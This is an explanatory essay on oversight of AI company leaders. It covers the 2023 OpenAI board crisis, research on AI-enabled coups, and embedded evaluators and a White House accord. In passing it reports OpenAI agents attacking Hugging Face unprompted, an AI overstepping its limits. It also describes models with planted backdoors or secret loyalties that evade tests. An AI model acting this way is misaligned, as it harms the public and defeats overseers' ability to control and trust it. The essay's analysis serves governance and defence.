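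Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a modest research preview and had not expected it to become so popular. The company said he had never had a financial interest in the fund and that his ownership was a temporary arrangement, which it has since ended. Altman conceded that he should have shown more grace and care in handling a dispute with a former director, whom he did not name. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the new board, wrote in The Economist that they had found him forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

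The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that trust had broken down. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that the directors had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer.

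OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers weighed each accusation. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. A report from investigators neither side had chosen would have been more convincing, though the findings may still be right.

### What the directors inferred, and why their vote failed

The directors inferred from Altman's past dealings with them that they could not rely on what he would tell them in future. They did not accuse him of stealing anything or planning to misuse a model. Candour matters more in a chief executive than in an engineer, because a part-time board learns most of what it knows about the company from the chief executive. If he isn't candid, the directors may not notice that their other controls have failed.

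Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati has denied trying to get Altman removed, and she signed the letter asking for his return. Sutskever said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

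Complaints that mostly come through one person are not independent evidence. Toner's examples add some evidence because they came partly from the board's own experience, but each has a possible innocent explanation, and the directors did not ask Altman to explain them. Sutskever testified that he had not shown Altman the memo because he feared Altman would make the problem disappear. That risk makes it hard to investigate anyone who controls the evidence. But by acting secretly, the directors lost the chance to discover their mistakes and to win over people whose support they would need.

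OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, so a collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money. Many also trusted Altman or thought the board had behaved recklessly, and the directors offered little evidence to change their minds. Staff could also leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. In these circumstances, even a board that was right about its chief executive could have lost.

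### A coup with fewer collaborators

Employees decided the outcome in 2023 because OpenAI could not build models without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, considers what might happen when leaders depend less on other people. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

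People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the country running. In August 1991, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. If AI systems could fight, plan, write software and administer a country, a leader would have fewer people to persuade.

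The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each person who joins has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 0.6% chance of staying secret (0.95^100), one that needs ten has a 60% chance, and one that needs three has an 86% chance. The 5% is invented, and real conspirators influence each other, but most large plots would fail at any similar rate.

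Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that could make such a coup possible. The first is open loyalty. A head of state or a company's leader might order developers to build systems that obey him. The second is exclusive access, in which a few people control a model that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons. The third is secret loyalty, in which a model behaves normally in tests while covertly advancing one person's interests. If that model helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on. An army might then adopt such models without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis.

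Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sophisticated secret loyalties from basic backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger phrase. They consider basic backdoors already feasible, citing an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But that backdoor mostly made the models produce gibberish, and the models were small by current standards.

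A model with a sophisticated loyalty to one person needs no trigger, because it would look for opportunities to serve them by itself. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but may gain them soon. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together in July without anyone telling them to, so their judgement about agency may already be out of date. Serving one person's interests reliably for years, in situations that person never foresaw, would still be much harder than that attack.

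### Remedies and their difficulties

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone with a coup, and to let outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties. They also want several independent groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no leader has sole access. Governments could buy military AI from more than one company, which would make it harder for one company's leader to control all of an army's AI systems.

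One objection is that rival companies already have similar models, so no leader could get far enough ahead to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research. Another objection is that a leader who gave AI systems enough power to take over a country couldn't be sure they would hand control to him. This might deter a cautious plotter, but it wouldn't protect anyone else if he went ahead anyway.

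Giving more groups access to a model that can design weapons makes a coup by one leader less likely, but it also creates more insiders who could misuse or steal the model. It seems better to let these groups inspect the model and see how the company uses it, without giving each of them a copy.

Training models to refuse has a different weakness, because whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. Reviewing each build would expose an engineer who secretly made that change, but it does less against a chief executive who can appoint the reviewers. After the unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt, xAI promised that employees could no longer make such changes without review. A promise like that protects users from the company's leaders only if the leaders' changes also need review and the reviewers can safely reject them.

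### Judging the leader or limiting the job

A board judging a chief executive has more evidence than a security officer judging an ordinary applicant. It can study years of her decisions and talk to people who worked for her. But many of those people hope for promotion or hold shares whose value depends on her, and she may decide which of them the directors meet. Research on executives' private misconduct helps little, because even if such misconduct doubles the risk of trouble, most executives with a history of it will cause none.

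It would also be hard to settle the question by studying one person more closely, since people with access to much of the same evidence still disagree about Altman's candour. One can ask, without resolving that disagreement, what any chief executive could do unchecked. In 2023 OpenAI's board had no information service of its own and could not keep the company running against the wishes of its staff. Those weaknesses would have mattered under any chief executive, even one everybody considered honest.

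Limits on the leader's job burden even a trustworthy leader, who has to wait for approvals and explain herself to people who may know less than she does. The limits also need an enforcer she can't overrule. In autumn 2026, AI companies began to give outsiders part of this role.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

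Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. This is a substantial concession, since CNA also cites a Reuters report that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

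Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access and weaker publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after that review.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ for each assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an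 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand their models during training, but will also publish findings.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's complaint about access is not unusual. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

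The restriction on conversations matters most if the suspect is a leader. Suppose an engineer knows that an executive has used an unreleased model with its monitoring switched off. If she isn't on the approved list and goes to Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that they have a way to get the company's response to things they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Those measures may be enough for a question about training data, but an employee who fears an executive needs to be able to talk to the assessors without the company knowing.

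The assessors are also mostly studying the models. ITPro reports that Apollo will examine whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". If a chief executive had made a model secretly loyal to herself, it might pass this test, because it would be doing what one of its developers intended. To find such loyalty, assessors would have to check who ordered each training change and whether the model treats some people's requests differently.

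Even with more access, they might still miss it. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident. A four-month stay gives people more time to read the important records themselves.

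### Auditors and committees under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, create an internal team to check that the monitoring works, engage an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing.

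| Overseer | Who chooses it | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk teams see, with some exclusions | No announced power to halt work; it can publish |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | No announced power to halt work; they can publish on agreed terms |
| Internal team under the accord | The company | The controls and monitoring it checks | It must see that problems are fixed, but it works for the company |
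| External auditor under the accord | The company | The accord sets no common minimum | It reports problems to the board committee |
| Board committee under the accord | The company | Reports from the teams and auditors | It must see that problems are fixed |

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date. So it is too early to judge how any of these bodies will behave.

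The order of the deadlines looks like a mistake, because a company's managers could choose the auditor before the committee has met. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires companies listed in the United States to have a committee of independent directors hire and supervise the auditor of their accounts, so that executives can't dismiss an auditor who finds a problem. AI companies could adopt the same rule before Congress requires it.

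A committee's independence also depends on who elects the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he could replace directors who opposed him. This limits what a committee can enforce, even if he has done nothing wrong.

The government has little power to enforce the accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body created to oversee it has no statutory authority. The body has told AI companies to report incidents, but it would need another law to punish one that refused. The accord itself, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A court can already do more than an assessor invited by the company, and the company's leaders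 can't choose the judge. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control in about 80 incidents. OpenAI's leaders can contest that claim, which no court has yet tested.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, under an agreement OpenAI made with the attorney general of Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. Altman sat on the committee for its first few months in 2024, but left when OpenAI made it independent. The power to halt a release is useful against a rushed launch, but would do less against an executive who misused a model inside the company, since he would not need to release it. To stop him, the committee would need to see records of how senior staff use internal models, and be able to suspend an executive's access without his consent.
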